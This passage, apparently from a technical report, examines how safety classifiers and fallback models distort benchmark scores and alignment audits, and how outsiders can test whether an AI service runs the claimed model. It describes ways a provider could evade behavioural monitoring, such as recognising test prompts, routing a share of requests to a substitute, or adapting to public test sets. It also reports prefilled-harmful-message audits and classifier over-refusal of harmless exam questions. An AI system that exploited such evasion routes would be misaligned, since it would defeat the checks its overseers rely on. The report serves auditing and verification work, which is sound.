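The two scores also limit what the third could be. Opus cannot have answered more questions correctly than it received, so the classifiers blocked at least 37.62% of the questions. They blocked at most 44.44%, because Fable itself answered 55.56% correctly. Dividing 55.56 by the percentage of questions that Fable was allowed to answer gives a score between 89% and 100% on those questions. Fable 5 therefore ranked 94th because the classifiers limited how much of its scientific ability an API customer without fallback could use in June, not because it is bad at science.

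Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to work out all three scores for Fable 5.1. It describes runs with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and gives the number of tasks they helped with. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, the command-line benchmark mentioned earlier, and SRE Bench, which tests site reliability engineering (keeping online services running). The numbers of passes are calculated from the published percentages.

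| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks ($n$) | 267 | 262 |
| Tasks with help from an Opus model ($k$) | 23 | 195 |
| Passed without help ($c$) | 211 | 28 |
| Passed with help ($d$) | 16 | 32 |
| Score counting fallback answers | 85.02% | 22.90% |
| Score counting blocks as failures | 79.03% | 10.69% |
| Score dropping blocked tasks | 86.5% | 41.8% |

On Terminal-Bench, the choice of rule changes the score by up to 7.5 points. On SRE Bench, the highest of the three scores is almost four times the lowest, and more than half of the passes involved another model. Unless the rule is stated, "Fable 5.1's SRE Bench score" could mean any of the three.

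The 16 and 32 passes with help include work by both Fable and Opus. These tasks take many steps, and Fable may have done most of them before a classifier fired. Counting such a task as a failure gives Fable no credit for that work, while counting it as a pass credits Fable with whatever Opus added.

An overall score can hide large effects on particular subjects. For Fable 5 in June, counting refusals as failures lowered the Vals Index, a composite of several tests, by only about 0.2 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%. How refusals were counted would still have mattered to a chemistry department, though a buyer comparing models for general office work could have ignored it.

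### Whether a ranking depends on the fallback model

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Fable 5 before launch and included answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, in all its scores. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the firm's Intelligence Index, the highest score at the time and about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from another company. Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Ordinary sessions trigger fallback less often, probably because they contain fewer graduate-level science questions.

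The index combines ten tests with different kinds of scores, so we can only estimate how much the 8% of tasks that Opus took over added to the score of Fable 5 with fallback. If Opus succeeded on 60% of them, it contributed $0.08\times60\approx5$ points, roughly Fable's whole lead over GPT-5.5. Fable 5 might therefore not have stayed ahead if Artificial Analysis had counted blocks as failures.

Fable 5's lead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, looks safer. Fable scored 53% with fallback on 9% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 alone scored below 46%. If Opus did as well on the blocked questions as on the whole exam, it contributed about 4 points, so Fable would have scored about 49% without those points and still come first. Fable would have lost its lead only if Opus had answered nearly all of the blocked questions correctly.

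Artificial Analysis later revised its index. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the index had nine tests by the time Anthropic released Opus 5, and that Fable 5 with fallback scored 60, one point behind Opus 5. The drop from 64.9 is not evidence that Fable got worse, because the two scores come from different versions of the index.

A third test gave figures that seem inconsistent. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) presents a benchmark of long professional tasks with checkable outcomes in 55 fields, developed with more than 250 industry experts. The AI systems tested in the original paper fully completed an average of fewer than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a switch and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus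 4.8, and its combined pass rate was 22.0%.

If the safeguards had diverted 35% of all tasks, the combined rate should have been

$$0.65\times22.8+0.35\times17.6\approx21.0\%.$$

To get 22.0%, the diverted share $x$ would have to satisfy $22.8(1-x)+17.6x=22.0$, which gives $x\approx15\%$. Rounding in the published rates could put $x$ between 13% and 17%, but not at 35%.

The evaluators may have calculated the figures from different sets of tasks. For example, if about 12 of every 35 refused tasks went to Opus and they left the other 23 out of the combined rate, diverted tasks would make up about 15% of the rest and the figures would agree. Counting those 23 as failures would not make the figures agree, because it would push the combined rate below 21%. The 35% might also include tasks where a classifier fired but Fable still finished the work. Knowing the number of tasks behind each percentage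 would settle how the figures were calculated.

GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks that Fable completed without a switch and 24.0% on the combined set, so the flagged tasks cannot have been much harder for it than the others. Fable's lower pass rate on the flagged tasks is therefore more likely due to the change of model than to their difficulty. Opus 4.8 is a weaker agent, and it often had to take over work already under way.

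The test will be hard to repeat exactly because the developers designed the benchmark to keep growing. Version 1.1 has 122 reference tasks, according to Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark.

### What dropping blocked tasks does to a score

Dropping the blocked tasks avoids crediting Fable with another model's answers or penalizing it for questions it was not allowed to answer. But it can also skew Fable's score, because the classifiers block tasks by subject rather than at random, and a model can be much better at some subjects than at others.

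Let $b=k/n$ be the blocked share, $a$ the pass rate on the remaining tasks, and $w$ the rate at which the same model would have passed the blocked ones. Its pass rate on the whole benchmark would be $(1-b)a+bw$, so dropping the blocked tasks overstates it by

$$a-\big[(1-b)a+bw\big]=b(a-w).$$

The bias is small if the classifiers block few tasks or if the blocked tasks are about as hard as the others. Measuring $w$ requires access to the model behind the classifiers. From the counts alone, Fable 5.1's true pass rate on SRE Bench could be anywhere from 10.7% (if it would have failed all 195 blocked tasks) to 85.1% (if it would have passed them all).

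The bias can also make a model look worse than it is, when the dropped questions are easy ones. In the June test described earlier, the safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, which are easy for a model of this kind.

LatchBio, which tests models on biology tasks, ran into this problem on the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1. In 10,552 runs, the safeguards almost always blocked work on pathogens, such as how viruses escape the immune system, but never blocked tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. On one drug development benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. If it had passed 5 of those 7, $S_{\text{dropped}}$ would have been 71%, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 96%, and that interval would apply only to the unusual tasks that get past the classifiers. LatchBio concluded that it could not easily compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 numerically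 and described differences in their reasoning instead.

Which tasks are blocked also depends on the harness. On another of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. If two teams each used one of these harnesses and dropped the blocked tasks, one would score the model on about half of the tasks and the other on about five sixths. Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically after it had run four commands. Longer tasks give the classifiers more chances to block the model, and LatchBio's long-horizon tasks all ended in refusals. The tasks that remain are therefore likely to be shorter as well as safer.

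To compare two models, a tester can score both on only the tasks that neither had blocked. Agents' Last Exam did something close to this when it compared GPT-5.5 with Fable on the tasks that Fable completed by itself. The comparison is fair for those tasks, but the winner may not be the better model on the removed tasks.

### Alignment after a switch

An audit for misaligned behavior follows whole conversations, and fallback can change the model halfway through one, whereas a benchmark question usually ends with an answer. Fable 5.1 showed slightly worse alignment with fallback than without it, which Anthropic attributes to the less well-aligned model that took over.

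That explanation may not cover every case. In the audit, Opus 4.8 took over after blocks for cybersecurity, and Opus 5 after blocks for biology and AI research. In Anthropic's larger audit of single models, Opus 5 scored slightly better on overall misaligned behavior than Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1. If each model behaved after a switch as it does alone, switching to Opus 5 should have slightly improved that score. The decline more likely came from Opus 4.8 or from the switch itself.

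To allow for the switch, the simple mixture formula used earlier for Fable and Opus needs a different last term:

$$m=(1-q)\,m_{\text{Fable}}+q\,m_{\text{Fable}\to\text{Opus}},$$

where $q$ is the share of conversations with a fallback and $m_{\text{Fable}\to\text{Opus}}$ is the rate of bad behavior in conversations that Fable starts and Opus finishes. Suppose again that Fable misbehaves in 2% of conversations and Opus in 4%, and that half of the conversations involve a fallback. If Opus behaves as it does alone, the overall rate is 3%, as before. If it misbehaves in 8% of the conversations it takes over, the rate is 5%, which is worse than either model alone. Separate audits of the two models would not reveal this.

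Opus might well behave differently in a conversation it did not start. Anthropic's API passes on what Fable 5.1 wrote to an Opus model but removes the reasoning behind it. If Fable had concluded that a user's claim to be authorized was doubtful but had not yet said so, Opus would have to notice the problem itself. When a classifier stops an answer partway through, Opus continues from the partial text if the developer is streaming the answer, and starts afresh if not.

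Anthropic already runs a related test in part of its main audit. Testers insert harmful messages written as if the model had said them, then look for bad behavior in its later replies. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible to this than Opus 5 and less so than Mythos 5, so models differ in how much an earlier speaker's words affect them. Real handovers are usually milder than this test because Fable's earlier messages are rarely harmful.

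Anthropic's comparison cannot isolate the effect of fallback, because the Fable 5.1 configuration had cyber classifiers and fallback while the Mythos 5.1 configuration had neither. A better test would run the same scenarios with the same classifiers twice, once with fallback and once with blocks that end the conversation, and add a run with Opus alone. The audit also had only about 720 investigations per model, compared with 4,100 in the main audit, so its margins of error should be around 2.4 times as wide.

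The declines were minor, so the broad finding that Fable 5.1 seldom misbehaves still holds. Fine comparisons are less reliable. Anthropic calls the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 slight, and a fallback effect of similar size could widen it or cancel it out. Anthropic also notes that misuse scores this low mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help, so a conversation can score worse after a switch to Opus even though the help has become less dangerous.

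Alignment results for a service can also go out of date when only the fallback changes. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with another model for cybersecurity requests, Fable's weights and classifiers would stay the same, but the audit with fallback would describe a combination no longer in use.

### Measuring the model, the service or both

Testers disagree about what a score under Fable's name should measure. Some want to measure the model itself, without help from Opus. This is the right aim for anyone who studies progress in AI or the danger of stolen weights, but it requires access to Mythos, which most outsiders lack.

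Artificial Analysis measured the service instead. Its customers want to know what they will get for their money, and with fallback on, they get some answers from Opus. With this approach, however, Fable's score rises whenever Anthropic chooses a better fallback model. The score also does not apply to API customers who leave fallback off.

Vals AI and Agents' Last Exam published results both with and without the fallback model's contribution. Anthropic similarly reported scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the command-line benchmark. Given the standard errors, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about one time in 20, so the safeguards probably lowered Fable's score by a few points. Readers can use the higher figure for claims about the weights and the lower one for claims about the public product.

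Publishing both scores is the best of these policies, but leaderboards usually rank models by one number, so they have to choose which score to use. For Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, that choice determined whether the model ranked second or 94th. Leaderboards also have to apply the same rule throughout. Vals AI's list of scores for Fable 5.1 appears to mix the rules, since it includes 22.90%, the SRE Bench score with fallback, and 5.83%, which matches the score on a legal benchmark without fallback.

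Testers can leave the choice to readers by publishing the four counts $n$, $k$, $c$ and $d$ for each benchmark, along with the name of every fallback model. Readers could calculate all three scores from the SRE Bench counts, but only a range for the third from the two GPQA percentages. Collecting the counts takes little extra work because Inspect records which model produced each answer, but testers have to look at those records. UK AISI warns that with fallback off, Inspect by default scores a refusal, typically as a zero that is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure", so a team that looks only at the final score may have counted blocks as failures without deciding to.

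## How sameness can be tested or proved

The provider knows which weights, classifier and fallback model produced an answer, but an outside checker usually has to trust the provider's account. The checker can get better evidence by comparing the service's answers with earlier ones, which works without the provider's help but can miss changes. The provider can also use cryptography or special hardware to prove what it ran. This is stronger evidence, but it covers only the parts of the service that the provider includes in the proof.

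### Comparing distributions of answers

Two systems are behaviorally the same if they give the same distribution of answers to the same prompts. Comparing single answers would not be enough, because a hosted model often answers one question in several ways. If $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the first system gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ is the probability for the second, the condition is

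$$P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y.$$

This is stricter than having equal averages. If one system always refuses prompt A and never prompt B, while another does the reverse, both refuse 50% of the time but behave differently on each prompt.

Nobody can try every prompt, so Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test the condition on a stated set of prompts. Their test has five steps:

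1. The tester chooses the prompts and settings. In the main experiments, models had to continue 25 Wikipedia passages in several languages for up to 50 tokens, at temperature 1.
2. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both systems. One of the systems can be a downloaded copy of the weights, or the same API at an earlier date.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, software counts the positions where both have the same token.
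4. The software computes a distance, $D=\bar k_{PP}+\bar k_{QQ}-2\bar k_{PQ}$. The first two terms are the average number of matches between answers from the same system, and $\bar k_{PQ}$ is the average between answers from different systems. If the systems are the same, $D$ should be close to zero.
5. The software shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recomputes $D$. The share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one is the p-value. If it is below 5%, the tester concludes that the systems differ.

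Suppose the first system answers a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat slept", and the second with "a cat sat" and "a cat slept". Each system's two answers match in two positions. Answers from different systems match in 1.5 positions on average, so $D=2+2-3=1$. But two of the three ways to divide the four answers into two pairs give a distance of 1, so the p-value is two thirds, and these answers are no evidence of a difference.

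The test works much better with larger samples. With ten answers per prompt, for a total of 250 from each system, its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against altered copies of open models. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which biases a model's word choices so that software can recognize its text.

A tester can choose what the software compares in step 3. For a claim about refusals, it can record only whether each answer is a refusal, so that the test compares refusal rates prompt by prompt and ignores differences in wording. Counting matching tokens detects more kinds of change, but many of them will not matter to a particular claim. Gao and colleagues found that token distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems. A large distance is therefore a good reason to repeat a benchmark,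 but it doesn't show how far the score has moved.

### Cheaper and more tolerant tests

Gao and colleagues' test sends each prompt several times, which costs money and creates a pattern that a provider could recognize. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one API answer per prompt. The tester runs a copy of the claimed model to generate 100 answers to the same prompt, scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under that model, and finds where the API's answer ranks among the 100. If the API runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the test checks whether the ranks from 100 prompts are spread evenly. The prompts are ordinary user requests, so the provider cannot easily single them out.

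This method reliably detected hidden system prompts designed to override a model's safety training. But it detected 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral only about as often as it raises false alarms. For many claims this would matter little, because a copy whose answers are so hard to distinguish from the original's will probably score about the same.

Zhu and colleagues also found a case where Gao's test was too sensitive. It flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time, because the service dropped a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged the model in only 21% of trials. The two systems differed under the strict definition, but hardly any published claim would depend on that space.

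Some APIs return the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, which reveal more than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses them to check whether a model has changed. The tester sends the prompt "x" repeatedly, asks for one token each time, and compares the average log probabilities from two periods. This method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking one endpoint (one model at one provider) every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for Gao's test. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

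The same group then found a way to get much of this sensitivity from text alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use what they call border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token. By the temperature formula given in the opening section, two tied tokens are equally likely at any temperature. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, its share against the other token rises from 50% to about 50.2%, which would take a huge sample to detect. At temperature 0.001, its share becomes

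$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.01/0.001}}\approx 99.995\%,$$

so the other token practically disappears.

Exact ties should almost never happen, but computers round numbers, and small variations between requests can tip a near tie either way. To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. About three quarters of the 131 endpoints tested had at least one border input. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each. One input would not be enough, because three draws from two equally likely tokens match a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed.

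Chauvin and colleagues report accuracy as the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would achieve 50%. Border inputs reached 90% at a cost of $2.20 per endpoint per year, while the best of the older text-only methods reached 61% at the same cost. The border-input method fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token the model produces.

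Tests that compare a host with one reference copy can also flag honest hosts, which may use different temperatures, penalties for repeating words, and default system prompts, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each host with 16 to 19 legitimate setups of the claimed model. The software scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, then adjusts the assumed temperature so that the scores center on zero. This removes most of the effect of honest differences in settings, which shift all the scores together, but individual answers from a substitute model still stand out. The test counts answers that score more than three standard deviations above what is typical for the claimed model, and flags the host if there are more of them than the legitimate setups would normally produce. In the experiments, the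 limit was between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers.

The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When another model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test's power to detect the substitution was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Gao's and Zhu's methods, adapted to allow for the same range of honest setups, had no power in the main comparisons. Mei and colleagues created the substitutions themselves by mixing answers from different models, so the results do not measure how often real hosts substitute models.

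Mei and colleagues' test was weakest when the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, served from its developer's own platform. On long answers, its power to detect the substitution was at most 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them going to the older model. A provider that left some servers on the previous release could therefore pass. The test also treats several quantized versions as legitimate, which involves deciding which differences matter, so a pass does not mean that the configuration is identical.

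### Changes on commercial services

Researchers have used these tests on services that people pay for:

| Test | What the researchers tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models | 11 differed from Meta's published weights |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | 4 endpoints for open models | Llama at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, differed from a local copy |
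| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025 | 189 endpoints over more than four months | 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints |
| Chauvin and colleagues, early 2026 | 53 endpoints over 23 days | Lasting changes on 8 endpoints |

The 2024 results may be out of date, since the hosts have had over two years to change their software, but they show how large an undisclosed difference can be. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

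Outsiders could rarely confirm the cause of a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports asking four companies about early detections. Two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. Open models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, so the fact that a model's weights can be downloaded does not guarantee that a host serves them unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues found public confirmation for one of their eight suspected changes. According to its changelog, the host Together AI began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion on January 29, 2026.

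Resellers are another source of substitutions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller's answers under the names GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models' answers on both mathematics and science questions.

Continuous monitoring also needs a much stricter threshold than a single test. A monitor that tests every hour at the usual 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* therefore flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. That threshold prevents most false alarms but can miss small changes, so a year without an alarm is weak evidence that none occurred.

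### When a test finds no difference

A test that finds no difference may simply have been too small. Suppose a service refuses 2% of a list of harmless requests, and a checker wants to know whether an update has doubled that rate to 4%. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the number of requests needed on each side is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.02(1-0.02)+0.04(1-0.04)\,]}{(0.04-0.02)^2}\approx 1{,}140.$$

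The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With 1,140 requests on each side, the checker would expect about 23 refusals before the update and 46 after it. With 500, the number in the opening example, the test would detect the doubling less than half the time, and with 100, about one time in eight. A provider that wanted to announce "no significant change" could get that result by running a small test.

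An equivalence test removes this incentive. As explained earlier, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within a margin stated in advance, so a small sample usually fails. If both true rates are $p$ and the margin is $\delta$, the number of requests needed on each side for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\cdot 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

With $p=2\%$ and a margin of 2 points, this gives about 840. A margin of 1 point would require four times as many, about 3,360, because $\delta$ is squared. If the update had raised the rate slightly, the checker would need still more. Sending the same prompts to both versions usually reduces the number needed, because much of the variation in a refusal rate comes from the choice of prompts.

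The monitoring methods described above are all difference tests. A pass means only that the test detected no difference, so *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating it as a certificate of faithful service. A tester could put an equivalence margin on Gao's distance, but choosing one would be hard because nobody knows in general how large a distance in matching tokens corresponds to a 2-point change in refusals. For a claim about refusals, measuring the refusal rate and putting the margin on that is simpler.

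### Why harmless prompts miss a new classifier

Many monitoring prompts are as innocent as the letter "x" or a passage from Wikipedia. There is a strong argument that such prompts cannot reveal a change to a safety classifier:

1. A test compares answers only to the prompts it sends.
2. A classifier changes the answer only when it flags a request.
3. If neither the old nor the new classifier flags any of the test prompts, both versions of the service give the same distribution of answers to all of them.
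4. So the test cannot detect the new classifier, however many answers it collects.

In symbols, let $b(x)$ be the chance that the classifier flags prompt $x$, and $R(y\mid x)$ the distribution of what the user then receives, such as a refusal or an answer from a fallback model. The service's answers follow

$$Q(y\mid x)=(1-b(x))\,P(y\mid x)+b(x)\,R(y\mid x).$$

Where $b(x)=0$, this is $P(y\mid x)$, the distribution without a classifier. Zhu and colleagues use an equation of the same form to describe a dishonest host that sends selected prompts to another model.

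The argument does not apply to most changes in weights. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming data and could then detect the change using Wikipedia passages. Fine-tuning usually alters numbers that the model uses for every prompt, so even a prompt as short as "x" can reveal an unrelated update. A monitor can therefore provide good evidence that the weights are stable without providing any about the safeguards. Anyone who took the lack of an alert in July 2026 as a sign that Fable 5 was unchanged could have missed the new cybersecurity classifier.

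Changes in effective weights can be just as hard to detect if a classifier controls when they apply. The invisible limits on Fable 5 affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. If 200 test prompts were a random sample of all traffic, the chance that at least one triggered the limits would be about 6%, and one slightly worse answer would not stand out.

The argument's weak point is the assumption in step 3 that classifiers never flag harmless prompts. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 ordinary exam questions in June. Harmless questions about virology or debugging can therefore reveal a change that Wikipedia passages don't. A prompt can reveal the change only if the old and new classifiers treat it differently, which is most likely near the boundary between what they allow and what they block.

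Testing with borderline prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a change. Suppose a new classifier changes the outcome for one ordinary request in 1,000. With 200 ordinary prompts, the chance of including at least one affected request is $1-0.999^{200}$, or about 18%, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 prompts. If the classifier changes the outcome for one in ten borderline prompts, 30 of them give a 96% chance. The tester also has to record stop reasons and the name of the model that answered, because a test based only on wording could miss a switch to a good fallback model.

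Borderline harmless prompts mainly detect changes in over-refusal. A provider could make a classifier better at catching disguised attacks without changing how it handles any of these prompts. Testing misuse robustness requires sending realistic attacks, and the provider may restrict an account that sends them. The checker therefore needs the provider's permission, but by asking for it, the checker lets the provider know which account is running the test.

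### When a provider wants to pass

Behavioral tests are even weaker when a provider tries to evade them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied several ways a provider can do this: run a quantized copy, send only some requests to a cheaper model, recognize test prompts and send them to the genuine model, or withhold information such as log probabilities. Ristea and Mavroudis summarize the results as showing that software-only tests do not reliably detect subtle substitutions.

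Arithmetic shows why it is hard to detect a provider that substitutes only some of the answers. If a share $\rho$ of requests goes to a substitute, the average features of the answers move by $\rho$ times the full difference between the models. Gao's distance is the square of that movement, so it shrinks to

$$D_\rho=\rho^2 D_1,$$

where $D_1$ is the distance if the substitute answers everything. At 20% substitution, only 4% of the distance remains. Mei and colleagues avoid much of this loss by counting unusual individual answers instead of comparing averages. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test for resellers that also estimates $\rho$.

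Fixed test prompts are harder to defend because other researchers need to see them to repeat the test, and once they are public the provider can see them too. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the prompts into a public set and a private one that changes over time. If the public prompts show no change while the private ones do, the provider has probably adapted to the public set. This helps only if the private requests look like normal traffic, which may require the checker to use several accounts and locations.

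Several of the best methods also require a copy of the claimed weights. Outsiders can therefore use Zhu's and Mei's tests on companies that host open models, but not on Claude or GPT. For closed models, outsiders can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones, which gives no evidence about whether the service ever matched the system in the provider's safety report.

### Proof from inside the provider

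A provider can close these gaps by giving checkers evidence about the computation itself. It has three main ways to do so:

| | Hash commitment | Trusted hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The provider fixed these exact files by a certain date | Particular software and weights produced this answer | A computation with the committed model and settings gives this answer, within a stated tolerance |
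| What it leaves out | Whether the service uses the files | Any classifier or router outside the protected area | Any separate model that the provider did not commit to |
| Whom the checker must trust | The provider, to run the files | The chip maker, and whoever checked the software | Nobody at the provider or chip maker, only the cryptography and its implementation |
| Cost | Almost nothing | Suitable chips, engineering work and key management | Many times the cost of the answer |

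In a **hash commitment**, the provider publishes the hash of its weights file when it releases a model. It cannot later present different weights as the original, because their hash would not match. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so the provider can keep them secret and show them only to an auditor. It can commit to a system prompt, a classifier and the router's rules in the same way. For a short text such as a system prompt, it should add a long random number before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could guess the text and check the guess against the published hash.

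A commitment would have helped with several of the disputes described earlier. If OpenAI had published a hash of the o3 weights it tested in December 2024, and another with the April release, comparing the two would have shown whether the weights were the same. But a provider can publish a correct hash and still serve another model. Replicate's deployment hashes have the same limit, since the customer relies on Replicate to run what the hash identifies.

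*AEX* (2026) describes a system of signed receipts that link an API request to its complete output. A receipt proves who vouched for the answer, which is useful when a provider disputes a published transcript. It doesn't prove which model ran, because the signature comes from the party the checker is worried about, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*.

### Signatures from trusted hardware

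A **trusted execution environment**, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. When it starts, the chip hashes the software inside and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, so the provider doesn't control the signature. The signed statement is called an attestation.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the enclave hashes the weights once, at startup. For each answer, it signs a statement covering the model's hash, the system prompt, the input and the output. The statement also includes a fresh random number from the checker, so the provider can't reuse an old signature. If both teams in the opening example had received such signatures with matching hashes, they could have ruled out a change in the weights or the system prompt as the cause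 of their different refusal rates.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) extends this to the original evaluation. The provider's weights stay secret, but anyone can read the server software. Inside the enclave, an automated auditor runs a benchmark and issues a certificate that ties the score to the hash of the weights. Later, the enclave that serves customers reports the hash of the weights it has loaded. If the hashes match, a customer knows that the score came from the weights being served, without seeing them or trusting the provider. This keeps the claim bound, at least as far as the weights are concerned.

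The attestation covers only what runs inside the enclave. Suppose a provider puts the model inside and leaves its safety classifier outside, in front of it. A blocked request never reaches the enclave, so the refusal comes back without the enclave's signature. The checker can tell that other software refused, but not which version of the classifier it was. Requests that get through return the same hash as before, so if a new classifier caused the rise from 12% to 19%, the checker could not learn this from the attestation.

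A router outside the enclave is easier to detect, provided the checker verifies every answer, because an answer from another model will carry a different hash or no signature. The remedy in both cases is to put the classifier and router inside the enclave too and include their hashes in the signed statement. A service such as Fable 5 would also need enclaves for its fallback models.

The checker still has to trust the chip maker's keys and the security of its hardware against physical and software attacks. Somebody also has to read the server software to confirm that it does what it is supposed to do, since a hash can only show that the program is unchanged. Song adds that the technology works only on particular graphics processors, not on Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. Anthropic runs Claude on both of these and on NVIDIA's chips, so if Song is right, it could attest only part of its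 traffic.

Cai and colleagues estimate that running a model in an enclave costs about 3 to 16% more, which many regulated customers could presumably afford. Ristea and Mavroudis see the engineering work and managing the signing keys at commercial scale as the larger obstacles. The provider also has to cooperate, and none of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey documented a way for outsiders to confirm that the API serves the evaluated system.

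### Zero-knowledge proofs

A **zero-knowledge proof** lets a provider show a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The provider first commits to its model's weights and settings. It can then send a proof with each answer that the committed model produced it. Anyone can verify the proof on an ordinary computer without trusting the provider or a chip maker.

Proofs are slow to generate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that an earlier system, zkLLM, took several minutes to generate one for a model with 13 billion weights. Song reports that the most efficient system he knew of took 71 to 93 times as long to generate a proof as the server takes to read the prompt. These systems also generate proofs for a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, while real servers use rounded decimals. The results can diverge over a long answer, and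 an honest provider may then be unable to produce a valid proof.

Song's own system, from November 2026, works with the numbers the server actually used. The provider commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and to how much rounding error each operation may have. After the answer is generated, the software picks random pieces of the computation and proves that each is within its allowed error. A provider that secretly used a smaller model would get nearly every piece wrong.

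Checking random pieces saves much of the work but can miss small deviations. By default, the proof rules out only cases where at least half of the computation, or half of the generated tokens, breaks the rules. If half of the pieces are wrong, the chance that 105 random checks miss all of them is $2^{-105}$. Even a provider that made $2^{64}$ attempts would have only about a $2^{-41}$ chance of passing. But a provider that substituted 49% of the tokens in every answer would stay under the limit. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work needed for the proof by about 6.6.

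That default tolerance would be far too loose for some claims. If a service refuses 2% of harmless requests, changes to a small number of tokens could double that rate. The proof is better suited to detecting wholesale substitution or heavy cost-cutting, which Song designed it to catch. It also doesn't cover external classifiers or summaries of the model's reasoning written by another model, unless the provider commits to those models separately.

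Song's prototype took 450 seconds of processing on a graphics card to prove an answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights, using a less demanding setting with 153 checks. Verifying a proof can take as little as 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet shown mathematically that this faster version keeps the weights and prompts secret. He also ran one part of the system alongside live serving software with a 30-billion-weight model, but the checked weights were public. These are useful demonstrations on open models, but they are still far from proving every answer of a large commercial service. A provider could instead prove a random sample of answers, as long as it did not know in advance which ones the checker would choose.

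### After a legitimate update

Cryptographic evidence can be difficult to use because even trivial changes affect it. Correcting a typo in a system prompt changes its hash, and so does the new date that claude.ai adds every day. A provider can handle the date by committing to a template with a blank for it. Routine updates to the serving software are harder to handle because each one can produce a new attestation, so attestations for a large service could multiply much as OpenAI's fingerprints did.

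An auditor can deal with this by publishing a list of approved hashes and adding to it after each update. Before adding a new configuration, the auditor has to check whether the update changed the result that matters. Hashes don't show this, so the auditor can use an equivalence test. For a refusal rate near 2% and a margin of 2 points, the auditor would need to send about 840 requests to each version while both are still available. The enclave's signatures would show that each answer came from the intended version.

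## Where laws and company policies draw the line

An auditor with a list of approved hashes decides after each update whether the old results still apply. Lawmakers have similarly had to decide which changes require a company to test its model or report on it again. Their rules depend on the training run, the computing power, the level of risk or the developer's own judgment. An update can change every refusal rate without affecting any of these criteria.

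### Models and systems in European law

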